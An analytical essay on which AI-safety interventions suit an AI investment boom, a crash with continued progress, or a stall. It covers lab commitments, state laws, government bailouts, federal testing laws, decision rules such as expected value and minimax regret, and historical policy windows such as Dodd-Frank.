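Researchers inside a lab can study unreleased models and see the data that went into them. In a boom they also have plenty of computing power, but their employer controls what they can share. OpenAI fired three employees in October for what it described as violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes their account. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, said former colleagues were now afraid to speak up.

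Researchers outside the labs have more freedom but less access than those inside, and a rich lab can try to buy them. Goodfire reportedly turned down an acquisition offer from OpenAI worth over $5 billion because it thought it could do more good independently. Most groups will never get such an offer, but labs compete for individual researchers in a similar way.

A crash could make computing time cheaper and researchers easier to hire for safety work. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on Remmelt's 2025 essay about preparing for a crash, pointed out that a lab can cut its training and research budget at short notice. The data centres that serve users cost far more and need years to pay for themselves. If demand disappoints, cloud companies will have too many chips and have to rent them out cheaply. University groups and non-profits could then afford experiments that only labs can run today. Another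 forum user expected many laid-off AI researchers to look for work in safety. Both gains depend on somebody still having money for computing time and salaries.

Cheap computing also helps people outside safety research. Remmelt worried that researchers freed from the pressure to ship chatbots would use the spare chips to invent more efficient kinds of model. That could restart progress that had stalled in a crash and make some safety research obsolete. An interpretability tool that depends on the internal structure of today's models may not work on a different design, whereas a good method for testing behaviour probably would.

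Technical research also matters because evaluations support most of the other interventions. An auditor or a federal testing agency can't do much with tests that fail to predict how a model will behave. In the NPR report, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it was very difficult to ensure that results apply outside the settings in which evaluators tested a model. Stanford researcher Anka Reuel said results get less reliable as evaluators move from single models to groups of agents. Better testing would make audits and laws more useful in all three scenarios, which is a good reason to keep funding this work even when the odds of a crash are unclear.

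### State transparency and audit laws

A lab can't withdraw from a state law as it can from a pledge, but so far the state laws mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Its fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. OpenAI burns about $123 million a day, or $3 million every 35 minutes.

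Anthropic's February policy change is a useful test of the approach. SB 53 requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that dropped a promise to pause would therefore have to explain why, but the law would not prevent it from dropping the promise.

Illinois SB 315 provides for outside audits from 2028, which would help show whether a lab follows its framework. The value of an audit depends on the auditor, and two California bills from 2025 proposed ways to oversee auditors and certifiers. SB 813 would have had the state approve private bodies to certify AI systems, and AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct. Neither had passed by the end of 2025. Their two-year session closed in August 2026, so sponsors would have to reintroduce either bill if it was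 still pending then.

Auditors also need to agree on how deeply to look. AVERI, an institute that former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, proposed four levels of assurance for this purpose (MINT Research, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026). A state could name one of these levels in its rules instead of leaving each lab and auditor to negotiate the scope, as happened with the embedded evaluators.

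In a continued boom, the main threat to these laws is the federal government. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. After a crash, the laws would still apply to the big labs. SB 53's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and if OpenAI's current revenue fell by 90%, it would still be ten times that.

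State laws probably add the most if investment crashes but AI progress continues, because labs that share less voluntarily must still report incidents. If progress stalls too, there will be less to uncover, but the laws will already be in place when investment recovers. Audit requirements are more vulnerable to a crash than disclosure requirements, because if the crash comes before 2028, labs will have a plausible case for postponing an expense they haven't yet had to bear.

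### Remmelt's case for acting after a crash

Many campaigners would consider all of this far too weak. Remmelt (2025), in *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, argued that a crash would offer the best chance for something stronger. Remmelt expects that executives who have lost their funding will struggle to fight off restrictions, journalists will turn against companies they used to admire, and the public will be angry about the wasted money as well as the harm. Groups that already dislike AI, such as artists, privacy advocates and environmentalists, can then push together for limits while the industry is too weak to stop them.

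Elsewhere he has listed limits on computing power, product liability, worker protections and rules against data scraping as possible aims. A crash would make laws aimed specifically at very powerful AI harder to pass, because people would doubt that such AI is coming. He also thinks preparation is worthwhile even if a crash is unlikely, because the opportunity would be so valuable.

He prefers a crash to a "warning shot", an accident serious enough to prompt action, because nobody knows when an accident will come and a convincing one means that dangerous models already exist. Even after an accident, the industry might win political support to build supposedly safer versions, and governments don't always respond rationally to a near-disaster.

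The Hugging Face attack has tested part of this. It drew public attention, led to OpenAI's August training pause, and helped bring about the evaluator pledges and the voluntary accord. But no binding federal limit followed in the next few months. This supports his doubts about relying on an accident during a boom, though it doesn't show that a crash would work any better.

The replies to his essay mostly questioned how much a crash would weaken the industry. Knight Lee expected larger companies to buy failed labs and people to keep using AI whoever owned it. He thought only investors, who are used to losing money, would be outraged. Mitchell Porter noted that Google has its own money and that OpenAI and Anthropic have rich backers in Microsoft and Amazon.

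Remmelt answered that these companies depend on a shared story about future profits, so one big failure would spread to the rest. Recent trading gives some support to both sides. On 20 November, Nvidia's shares fell more than 12%, and Anthropic's fell more than 20% a day after its share offering. On 4 December, chipmakers' shares fell after a report of OpenAI's revenue shortfall, but Anthropic's barely moved. If one lab can collapse while another stays rich, the industry will still have plenty of money to lobby legislators.

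He also accepted an important part of Nesov's reply, that labs could cut their research budgets, benefit from cheap computing and wait for investors to return. He concluded that a market crash wouldn't be enough to deter them without an organised movement, but the essay doesn't explain how to build one. His case is much stronger as an argument for preparing a campaign in advance than as a prediction about what a crash would do.

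### Whether governments would rescue the labs

Another objection is that the labs might never become poor enough. In a reply to Remmelt, Karthik Tadepalli argued that the US government would probably prop up AI companies, partly because of competition with China. Remmelt disagreed but said he would change his mind if, for example, military contracts increased greatly or the government gave support on the scale of the $280 billion CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidised chip manufacturing and research. He had earlier lowered his estimate of the odds of a crash because of the incoming Trump administration's ties to technology investors.

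The administration has since bought into private business on an unusual scale. The federal government holds stakes in 41 companies, according to a Cato Institute analysis cited in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Trump told TIME that the US might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). He has also considered a stake in Nvidia. Altman reportedly discussed offering the government 5% of OpenAI, though he presented this as a way for the public to share in AI's profits (Mint, 2026, *Maybe I should do it*).

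The government's commitments are still far below Remmelt's threshold. A February report put them at about $10 billion, mostly for a stake in the chipmaker Intel. That is under 4% of the CHIPS Act's $280 billion and would cover less than three months of OpenAI's cash burn. A package the size of the CHIPS Act could cover OpenAI's projected 2027 losses seven times over, so the government could afford a rescue if Congress agreed to one.

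Agreement would be difficult because opposition to an AI rescue comes from both the left and the right. The Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* recounts how OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, floated a federal "backstop" for AI infrastructure in November 2025 and retreated after a public outcry. Horowitz's *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem* compares an AI rescue with the bank bailouts that helped to create the Tea Party. Ramzanali told Hendrix that paying a technology company directly would be politically poisonous, but that loan guarantees and other indirect help would be less so.

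Some critics think the indirect help has already started. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, borrow a distinction between overt bailouts, such as cash, and covert ones, such as looser rules. They count a permitting bill that the Senate has passed as covert because it would make data centres easier to build. They also cite a White House request on 12 November for agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* also counts tax credits and export deals as bailouts. These are opponents' descriptions, and a government may favour an industry without believing that it is about to fail. But such help could keep labs in business, and some of it would weaken the liability rules that Remmelt hoped a crash would strengthen.

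Tadepalli's objection looks stronger now than it did in 2025, at least for a crash before Trump's term ends in 2029. The White House has already pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate its chief executive, Jensen Huang, so it is willing to step in for an AI company it considers strategic.

A rescue could still make it easier to impose safety conditions, such as independent testing before release, because a lab that needs public money is in a poor position to refuse them. This works for loans and share purchases, where the government can require the lab to accept the conditions before signing, but much less well when the rescue consists of relaxed regulations. Government ownership also creates a conflict of interest, since a regulator that owns shares in a lab loses money if it blocks a profitable model.

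### A federal testing or licensing law

A federal testing law would make developers submit powerful models for examination before release. Licensing would go further by requiring developers to get permission to build or sell them. In a 2024 forum discussion, *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts*, Remmelt considered recommending a form of licensing in which developers specify what a model is for and independent auditors vet the safety tests.

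Either law would fix the main flaw in the voluntary agreements, which is that a lab can choose its examiner and end the arrangement. Neither law looks close to passing. Trump has praised AI executives for their "self-policing", and Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer quote him as refusing to allow any "robust regulation" of AI. Both writers expect a new Democratic majority in Congress in January, but Trump could veto its bills, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

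The case for a testing law is strongest in a crash during which AI progress continues, since that is when labs have the most reason to hurry. A crash could also give Congress a reason to legislate, but probably about the damage voters have noticed. After the dot-com crash and the accounting scandals that followed it, Congress passed a law on company accounts and auditors. A safety law might need to pass alongside financial reforms, which would be possible only if the proposal had been drafted beforehand.

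If progress stalls, labs would give up little by accepting a licensing rule, because they would have few new models to license. The rule would bind them when progress resumed. But during the stall, legislators might not see the point of it. *Radical Optionality* offers a partial answer by arguing that the government should build its capacity to oversee AI now, because nobody knows which capabilities and risks will appear. It assumes, among other things, a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years, which a stall would make people doubt. An agency that already has staff and equipment might survive those doubts more easily than a proposal to create one.

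### Enforcing existing law

Regulators and state attorneys general can act without a new law. In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware used their authority over charities to win conditions on OpenAI's restructuring, including a safety committee that can halt releases. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and competition, confirmed an investigation of several AI labs in September 2026. Trump also threatened penalties for rogue agents in the interview where he mentioned government stakes. But the White House's November request to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents favors leniency, and federal agencies are unlikely to ignore it.

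A crash would probably produce more legal cases, mostly over harm to investors. Common Dreams' *Not One Dollar* cites a report that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock-market regulator, has begun examining possible accounting problems at Nvidia. An accounting case won't make a model safer, but it might make internal safety documents public. Anthropic is now a listed company, so investors could also sue if it misled them about its safeguards.

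In a crash, the threat of huge damages may not deter a company close to bankruptcy from a risky release, because it can't lose more than it has. Orders to stop an activity don't have this problem, so enforcement should rely more on them and less on damages and fines, especially while capabilities are still improving. If progress stalls, fewer new models will need urgent attention, leaving more time for slow cases about past harm.

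### Public campaigning

In the autumn, campaigners benefited from the public attention that the July attack had brought to catastrophic risk, and from Amodei's call for a slower pace, which gave them support from inside the industry. So far, they have mainly got voluntary measures. Their influence is also hard to separate from that of the attack itself or of the researchers who left the labs.

The price fall has already prompted a different campaign. On 20 November, the watchdog Revolving Door Project asked Democrats to rule out public money for the industry under any circumstances (*RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout*, 2026). That fits Remmelt's expectation that financial losses would bring new opponents forward. These opponents care mostly about taxpayers, energy bills and corporate power, though, so a safety group that joins them may end up with a law that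 does nothing about dangerous models. The group would also have to choose between opposing every rescue and supporting one with strict conditions, because it can't credibly do both.

Campaigners have the best material in a crash if AI progress continues, because the public is angry and new models keep arriving. If progress stalls, the anger may remain while the fear of powerful AI fades. Campaigns for liability or worker protections could still succeed, but a campaign against superhuman AI would struggle to get attention.

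### An international agreement on the pace of development

The US and China agreed in September 2026 to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but they didn't agree to limit AI development. During an investment boom, each government has a strong reason to fear falling behind. Trump defended Huang's return to Nvidia as essential to keeping America's lead over China.

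A crash could make it easier to agree on a ceiling for large training runs. If labs have already cut back, the ceiling will barely restrict them when governments sign it, but it will bind once money returns. This would require both American and Chinese labs to be cutting back. An American crash that left Chinese spending intact would make Washington less willing to accept a ceiling, particularly if models were still improving. China's leading developers are large technology companies or have such companies as investors, as Porter pointed out, so they might well keep spending for longer.

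An agreement on the pace of AI development is easiest to accept in a crash that stalls progress in both countries. But leaders are also least interested in one then, because they have no race to slow down. Better communication and ways to verify each other's computing use would be worth developing in any scenario, since they take years to build and the agreement would need them.

### The seven interventions compared

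In the table, E marks entries based mainly on evidence about AI companies or governments, and A marks entries based on argument. Every crash entry is marked A, though research on airlines and other workplaces supports the claim that labs would take more risks when short of cash.

| Intervention | Continued boom | Crash with continued progress | Crash with a stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab commitments and embedded evaluators | Useful access on terms that labs largely control (E) | Labs need revenue and may shorten testing (A) | Cheap for labs to keep but easy to drop (A) |
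| Technical research | Best access inside labs, more freedom outside (E) | Slow projects inside labs at risk; cheaper computing outside (A) | More time, but new model designs could make some work obsolete (A) |
| State transparency and audit laws | Disclosure with small fines; labs can rewrite their frameworks (E) | Information keeps coming when labs volunteer less (A) | Less to uncover, but rules ready for a recovery (A) |
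| Federal testing or licensing law | White House opposition (E) | Greatest need, with uncertain odds of passage (A) | Cheap for labs to accept, but little political interest (A) |
| Enforcement of existing law | Investigations under way, alongside efforts to limit liability (E) | More investor cases; fines deter failing labs less (A) | Time for slow cases about past harm (A) |
| Public campaigning | Public attention after an incident, mainly voluntary measures in return (E) | Anger and new models together, though anger may centre on money (A) | Better prospects for liability than for limits on superhuman AI (A) |
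| International agreement on pace | Talks without limits (E) | Difficult if only one country's investment crashes (A) | Cheapest to sign and hardest to interest leaders in (A) |

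## Choosing a mix of work

An organisation with scenarios, rough odds and some idea of what each kind of work achieves still needs a rule for choosing what to work on. A hypothetical safety group, for example, can spend its budget on one of three projects. It can place evaluators inside frontier labs, write ready proposals (policies drafted, costed and sponsored before the event that makes them possible to pass), or build independent testing capacity with its own staff and computers outside the labs.

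The group puts the odds at 50% for a continued boom, 35% for a crash with continued progress and 15% for a crash with a stall. It then scores each project from 0 to 10 in each scenario. The scores are invented too, but they follow the arguments about each kind of work. Access to labs is most valuable while the boom lasts, and ready proposals when a crash opens a policy window.

| Project | Continued boom | Crash with continued progress | Crash with a stall | Expected value | Maximum regret |
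|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside labs | 10 | 4 | 2 | **6.7** | 5 |
| Ready proposals | 3 | 9 | 5 | 5.4 | 7 |
| Independent testing | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6.2 | **4** |

The last two columns come from two different decision rules, and they lead to different choices.

### Expected value

The expected value of a project is the average of its payoffs, weighted by the probability of each scenario:

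expected value = sum over scenarios of (probability × payoff)

For lab work this is 0.5 × 10 + 0.35 × 4 + 0.15 × 2 = 6.7, the highest of the three, so the group should place evaluators inside labs.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains the general theory, in which "utility" measures how good an outcome is. Utility need not rise in proportion to money. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that an extra ducat is worth less to a rich man than to a poor one. A safety group should likewise score its work by the harm it expects to prevent, not by the number of reports it expects to publish.

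One argument for maximising expected utility is that it does best over a long series of choices, but this argument is weaker for a group that may face only one AI crash. Other arguments start from conditions that a rational person's preferences should meet and show that anyone whose preferences meet them will act as if maximising expected utility.

The rule also shows how far the odds would have to move before the choice changed. Keep the two crash scenarios in the ratio 7 to 3 and let *q* be the total chance of a crash. The expected values are then:

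- evaluators inside labs: 10 − 6.6*q*
- independent testing: 6 + 0.4*q*
- ready proposals: 3 + 4.8*q*

Lab work does best if the chance of a crash is below 57%, independent testing from 57% to 68%, and ready proposals above that. A group that thinks the chance is between 25% and 45% doesn't need a better estimate, because lab work does best across that whole range.

### Minimax regret

Regret is the gap between what a project yields in a scenario and what the best project for that scenario would have yielded:

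regret = best payoff in the scenario − payoff of the chosen project

The minimax regret rule is to choose the project whose largest regret is smallest. Across the three scenarios, lab work has regrets of 0, 5 and 3; ready proposals have 7, 0 and 0; and independent testing has 4, 2 and 0. The group should choose independent testing, because its largest regret, 4 points, is the smallest of the three.

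The statistician Leonard Savage described the rule in 1951. In *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, the economist Charles Manski (2009) recommends it to officials who must choose a policy when the research doesn't show which is best. The rule needs no probabilities, which is attractive when nobody has a good estimate of the odds of a crash in AI investment.

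However, the rule also ignores the odds even when people have estimates of them. If the chance of a continued boom were 95%, the rule would still select independent testing, even though lab work would have an expected value of 9.7 and testing only 6.0.

The minimax-regret choice can also depend on projects that the group doesn't choose. Suppose ready proposals turn out to be impossible because no legislator will sponsor them. The best available payoff in a crash with continued progress then falls from 9 to 7, which reduces the maximum regret of lab work from 5 to 3. Testing still has a maximum regret of 4, so the rule now favours lab work. It seems odd that losing the option of writing legislation should change the choice from testing to lab work. Comparing projects by expected value avoids this problem.

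### Robust decision making

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, developed robust decision making, a planning method for problems where people can't agree on the odds. Planners start with a few candidate plans and work out how each would perform in many possible futures, often by simulating thousands on a computer. They look for what the bad results have in common, change the plans to fix those weaknesses, and test them again.

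The method has no single formula, but a common version chooses the plan that keeps regret below a set limit in the widest range of futures. With a limit of 4 points, independent testing passes in all three scenarios, and each of the other projects fails in one. With a limit of 3, every project passes in exactly two, so the result depends on the limit the planner picks.

In an early application of the method, researchers compared a carbon tax alone with a carbon tax plus subsidies for clean technology across 1,611 simulated futures. The tax alone did better when climate damage was small and new technology spread easily. The combination did better in most other cases, and where it did worse, the difference was small. People with different expectations about the climate could therefore agree on the combination.

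The most useful step for the safety group is to negotiate a better contract, which would help it more than a better forecast would. Lab work does badly in a crash partly because a lab can end the evaluators' access. Suppose the group negotiates the right to keep its testing tools and continue the work elsewhere, and this raises the crash payoffs from 4 and 2 to 6 and 4. The expected value of lab work then rises to 7.7 and its maximum regret falls to 3, so it becomes the best choice under both rules.

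*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends robust decision making to governments that can't afford every capability an AI crisis might require. Under this approach, they would favour capabilities that are valuable in many futures, add cheap protection against the most severe futures, and review the choice when agreed warning signs appear. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly advises investing in what is useful across scenarios, such as evaluation standards, monitoring and safety research. This advice favours work such as independent testing, but there is little evidence so far on whether organisations that plan this way get better results.

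### When to split the budget

If returns are linear, meaning twice the money achieves twice as much, splitting a budget gains nothing in expected value. Spending half on lab work and half on independent testing gives 0.5 × 6.7 + 0.5 × 6.2 = 6.45. Any other mix is also a weighted average of the three expected values, so none can exceed the 6.7 from spending everything on lab work.

Minimax regret can favour a split even with linear returns. In the example, the best mix under this rule is about 29% lab work and 71% testing, which has a maximum regret of 2.9 instead of 4. Its expected value is 6.3, which is 0.4 points less than that of lab work alone. The example's numbers are invented, but Manski (2009), in *The 2009 Lawrence R. Klein Lecture*, shows that the rule leads to split allocations in a large class of problems.

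Returns usually diminish, though. The first evaluator inside a lab will probably find more than the twentieth. A simple model is that a project's results grow with the square root of its budget, so a quarter of the money achieves half as much. If *v* is a project's expected value with the whole budget and *x* is its share of that budget, the group wants to maximise the sum of *v*√*x* over all projects.

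At the best split, the last dollar does equal good in every project, because otherwise the group could gain by moving it. The last dollar's effect is proportional to *v*/√*x*, so the shares have to follow the squares of the expected values:

| Project | Expected value | Squared | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside labs | 6.7 | 44.9 | 40% |
| Ready proposals | 5.4 | 29.2 | 26% |
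| Independent testing | 6.2 | 38.4 | 34% |

This mix scores 10.6, compared with 6.7 if everything goes to lab work. An equal three-way split scores only 0.4% less than the best mix, so the group would gain little by refining the exact percentages. The best shares also change gradually with the chance of a crash. If that chance rises from 35% to 60%, the share for lab work falls from about 50% to 33%, whereas with linear returns it would fall from 100% to zero.

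A separate argument for an equal split applies when the group knows very little. *Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity*, a forum post, summarises work by Georg Pflug, Alois Pichler and David Wozabal, who found that dividing money equally nearly maximises the worst-case expected value if uncertainty is high and similar across all options. That condition probably doesn't hold here, because there is much better evidence about what evaluators achieve in a boom than about what ready proposals achieve in a crash.

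### Invented payoffs and false precision

One objection is that the group made up its scores, so the decimals mean nothing. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* illustrates the problem with someone deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. The best outcome is being dry without an umbrella, followed by being dry with one, then being wet. If those outcomes score 10, 5 and 0, the person should take the umbrella, by 5 to 4. Scores of 8, 4 and 2 keep the same ranking but change the distances between outcomes, and the person should then leave the umbrella at home, by 4.4 to 4.

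The safety group's choice is just as sensitive to small changes in the scores. If lab work in a boom scores 9 instead of 10, its expected value falls to 6.2 and it ties with independent testing. Few people could confidently say whether embedded evaluators deserve a 9 or a 10.

Manski's warning about policy research applies here too. Definite findings get researchers attention, which tempts them to make assumptions they can't defend. He calls the trade-off the "Law of Decreasing Credibility": the stronger the assumptions, the less credible the conclusion. The odds have the same weakness as the payoffs. The encyclopedia's companion article on rivals to expected utility, also called *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists imprecise probabilities as one of the four main challenges to the theory.

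Ranges show the uncertainty in these estimates better than single numbers do. If every payoff could be a point too high or too low, lab work is worth between 5.7 and 7.7 and testing between 5.2 and 7.2, so the group can't reliably tell which is worth more. It can still rely on some comparisons that need only a ranking. For example, independent testing isn't the worst project in any of the three scenarios, and that remains true under many different scores.

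A director who chooses a mix without numbers is still making judgements. Sending everybody into the labs, for example, means assuming that a crash is fairly unlikely or that lab work would survive one. The calculation lets colleagues see and debate that assumption. The calculation should guide the choice only when its answer stays the same across the numbers they consider reasonable.

### Specialised organisations in a diversified field

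A group of six people would struggle to follow the 40-26-34 split. Two would have to cover independent testing, and one or two would draft legislation, find sponsors and keep up with Congress. Teams often need a minimum size before they achieve much, so returns may rise at first and diminish only later. The six would probably do better to choose one project.

Manski gives an example of how this can be compatible with diversification. A fatal disease infects a whole community, and doctors have two treatments. One works, nobody knows which, and taking both is deadly. Each patient has to bet on one treatment, but a health agency can guarantee that half the community survives by giving each treatment to half the patients. Giving everyone the same treatment saves either everyone or no one. Manski thinks one can reasonably argue for either policy, but the case for splitting gets stronger if some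 patients fall ill later, because doctors can learn from the first wave.

The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar argument about when AI will transform the world. In a 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he says individuals needn't prepare for every possible date, as long as somebody in the field is preparing for each plausible one. He thinks people should do the work they are well placed to do, and that the mistake is to treat one date as certain and let everyone else plan for it too.

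He also thinks it's a mistake to choose a plan to minimise regret instead of maximising impact. He mostly means the fear of feeling foolish if a project becomes obsolete, not regret as the minimax regret rule defines it. But his criticism also applies to that rule, because it can sacrifice a lot of expected impact to avoid an unlikely loss.

If every organisation uses the same table, they will all get 6.7 for lab work and choose it, so the field won't diversify. Each organisation should instead consider how much good another dollar would add to what the field already does. Suppose 70% of the field's money goes to lab work, 20% to independent testing and 10% to ready proposals. With square-root returns, the next dollar does about twice as much good in ready proposals as in lab work (5.4/√0.1 against 6.7/√0.7), even though ready proposals have the lowest expected value in the table. An organisation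 that is unusually good at drafting laws has even more reason to work on ready proposals.

This requires someone to know the field's current mix. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay for the research group Forethought, Ord suspects that people who work on AI risk have gone beyond hedging against early transformative AI and are betting on it, but he isn't sure, because the full portfolio is hard to see. A commenter on the forum version argued that the field doesn't hedge well even against early AI, because too few people work on slowing AI down. Large funders are in the best position to settle this. Coefficient Giving, the largest of them, could count its grants by the scenario in which they would be useful and fill much of any gap itself.

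### Betting on short timelines

Someone who expects transformative AI within a few years may prefer to bet on a continued boom. Another commenter on Ord's essay argued that most people should focus on short timelines. Work for the near future is easier to target because less will have changed by then. The commenter also thinks it does more good, because AI would be more dangerous if it arrived early. Such work tends to remain useful if AI takes longer, whereas work designed for a distant future helps less if AI comes soon. The commenter put the chance that AI fully automates AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five.

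A short deadline also leaves less time for a crash. If a 50% chance of a crash is spread evenly over four years, the chance in the first two is 29%. Lab work is then worth 8.1 and independent testing 6.1. But AI shares are already falling, so the risk may be concentrated in the near term. In that case, a short deadline strengthens the case for lab work much less.

Short timelines also count against slow projects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that many of the preparations it recommends might not be finished in time under the shortest credible timelines. Ord gives the example of a book that takes five years to have an effect. He sees about a one in five chance of transformative AI before then, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. If independent testing also took five years and the group's scores didn't already allow for this, its score would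 drop from 6.2 to 5.0, or to 3.1 if the chance of transformative AI in that time were 50%.

Ord thinks such a discount is often worth accepting, because a person's best long-term project may be many times better than their other options. But in the invented example, the highest expected value is less than 25% above the lowest, so the discount could easily change which option is best. It would matter much less to someone with a rare chance to found a new testing institute or rise to a senior government job.

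Even a group that bets on short timelines should avoid depending on one company. Ord suggests that a burst bubble could remove today's overextended leaders by 2035, and a badly indebted lab could fail much sooner. Evaluators would lose less of their work in such a failure if they could move their methods to another lab.

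## Keeping policy proposals ready for a crisis

The invented scores for ready proposals are based on the assumption that a prepared bill becomes much more valuable once a policy window opens. Two American financial laws offer a partial test of that assumption. A window for AI laws has also opened without a crash, because the Democrats won the congressional elections of 3 November 2026.

### How policy windows open

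The political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He conducted 247 interviews with officials, lobbyists and researchers who worked on American health and transport policy, and asked why some ideas became law suddenly after years of neglect. He concluded that three things develop largely independently of each other:

- Problems are conditions that people think the government should fix. An accident or an alarming statistic can push one to the top of the agenda.
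- Solutions are proposals that specialists write and revise for years, often before anyone has a use for them.
- Politics covers elections, the public mood and pressure from organised groups.

A law becomes likely when somebody brings together a recognized problem, a policy proposal, and favorable political conditions. Kingdon found that the chance to do so is usually brief. Attention moves on, sympathetic officials leave, or politicians decide that they have already dealt with the matter. Sometimes the chance passes because nobody has a workable proposal.

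Supporters of a solution can also attach it to a new problem. Advocates of urban public transport presented much the same trains and buses as a cure first for traffic jams, then for air pollution, and then for the energy shortage of the 1970s.

A market crash or a cyberattack creates an opportunity for new policy by exposing a problem, and an election does so by changing who holds power. After a crash, advocates of AI testing would have to explain how testing relates to the problem that voters noticed, while after an election they have to persuade a new majority to spend its limited time on testing instead of its other priorities.

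The economist Milton Friedman put the case for preparation more bluntly in a 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom*. He wrote that only a crisis produces real change, and that what people then do depends on "the ideas that are lying around". For example, he argued for floating exchange rates in a 1953 essay, and the major economies adopted them in 1973, after the fixed-rate system broke down.

Friedman was an advocate describing his own strategy, and Kingdon mostly explained events after they had happened. Neither estimates how likely a prepared proposal is to succeed, and many fail. For example, national health insurance had detailed plans and powerful supporters when Kingdon did his interviews, but Congress passed none of the plans.

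### What preparation did in 2002 and 2010

In the summer of 2007, Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor at Harvard, proposed a federal agency for consumer finance. She modeled it on the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which Congress had created in 1972. She pointed out that Americans couldn't buy a toaster with a one-in-five chance of bursting into flames, but could get a mortgage with the same chance of costing them their home. In 2008 she and Oren Bar-Gill, another law professor, published a long article setting out the legal and economic case for the agency.

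Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008. In March 2009, members of Congress introduced bills to create a consumer financial protection agency, and the Obama administration put a version into its reform plan in June. Congress created the agency in July 2010 as part of the Dodd-Frank Act, three years after Elizabeth Warren's first article proposing it. The Senate passed the final text by 60 votes to 39, with three Republicans in favour.

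Warren had proposed an independent commission, but Congress created a bureau inside the Federal Reserve, exempted most car dealers from its authority, and let a council of other regulators block its rules. Her preparation probably helped get a consumer agency into a law that was mainly about banks, though nobody can know whether Congress would have created one anyway.

President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened the rules on company accounts and auditors, 35 days after the telecoms company WorldCom disclosed on 25 June 2002 that it had hidden $3.8 billion of expenses. Congress had already been working on reform for months, following the collapse of the energy company Enron in December 2001. The House had passed a bill in April, and the Senate Banking Committee had held ten hearings and approved a stronger bill a week before WorldCom's disclosure. The WorldCom scandal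 mostly removed the opposition to a bill that already existed.

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, attacked the act in a 2005 article that called it "quack corporate governance". She reviewed the research on four of its requirements, including its limits on the consulting that auditors can sell to their clients, and found little evidence that they would improve companies' accounts. She argued that Congress had panicked and adopted old proposals whose supporters had been waiting for a chance to promote them. She wanted to make these requirements optional.

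Robert Prentice and David Spence replied in 2007 that Congress had drawn on years of debate and that Romano had underrated the evidence for the requirements. The consulting limits support their point about the debate, because the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission had pushed for similar limits in 2000 and had to accept a weaker rule after accounting firms and their allies in Congress fought him. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, later argued more generally against waiting for calm. In his view, a well-organised industry usually defeats a scattered public in ordinary times, so a flawed law passed after a crisis may be the only one available.

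Coffee's argument fits AI well, since Congress passed no binding limits during the boom. But Romano's criticism is serious, because keeping proposals ready also makes it easier to pass a bad one quickly. Safety groups should use quiet periods to test their proposals as well as draft them. For example, the evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI could record which kinds of access helped them find problems, and a testing law could then require that access.

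### Ramzanali's plan for an AI crash

Ramzanali sees Dodd-Frank as a warning, arguing that Congress assembled most of the law quickly and with too little debate. The largest American banks are now bigger than they were before 2008, and in 2023 the government rescued Silicon Valley Bank, which regulators hadn't listed as important to the whole system. He acknowledges research that found the financial sector safer after Dodd-Frank. He told Hendrix that people reacting to a crisis lack the "imaginative capacity" for big ideas, so he wants the debate to happen beforehand.

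His proposals fall into eight groups. The table's last column lists ways they could be used to reduce catastrophic risk. Most of these are inferences he doesn't make himself.

| Group | Main proposals | Possible use for AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Financial engineering | Ban circular share deals if they helped to cause the crash, disclose data-centre debt, end state and local subsidies | Shows who finances large computing sites |
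| Fraud | Prosecute executives under existing law | None directly |
| Public cloud | Buy stranded data centres cheaply | Computing for outside researchers |
| Public research | Fund AI research that companies drop, such as work on medicine and energy | Could include safety research |
| Workers | Expand unemployment insurance, create public jobs for digital workers, limit workplace surveillance | Governments could hire people to test models |
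| Separation | Stop AI developers from owning data centres or chip businesses | Cloud companies would have less reason to protect a lab |
| Utility rules and a digital regulator | Require cloud companies to identify their customers, and make model developers treat customers equally | An agency that could take on safety duties |
| Surveillance | Ban advertising, prices and wages based on personal data | None directly |

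None of the eight groups includes safety tests for AI models, reporting of dangerous incidents or limits on dangerous capabilities. Ramzanali mentions catastrophic misuse once, in his conclusion, where he says that AI tools for biological design could help terrorists and lists this among other possible crises that need their own plans. That limit is reasonable for a paper about over-investment, but Congress could adopt his whole programme and still have no way to stop a dangerous release.

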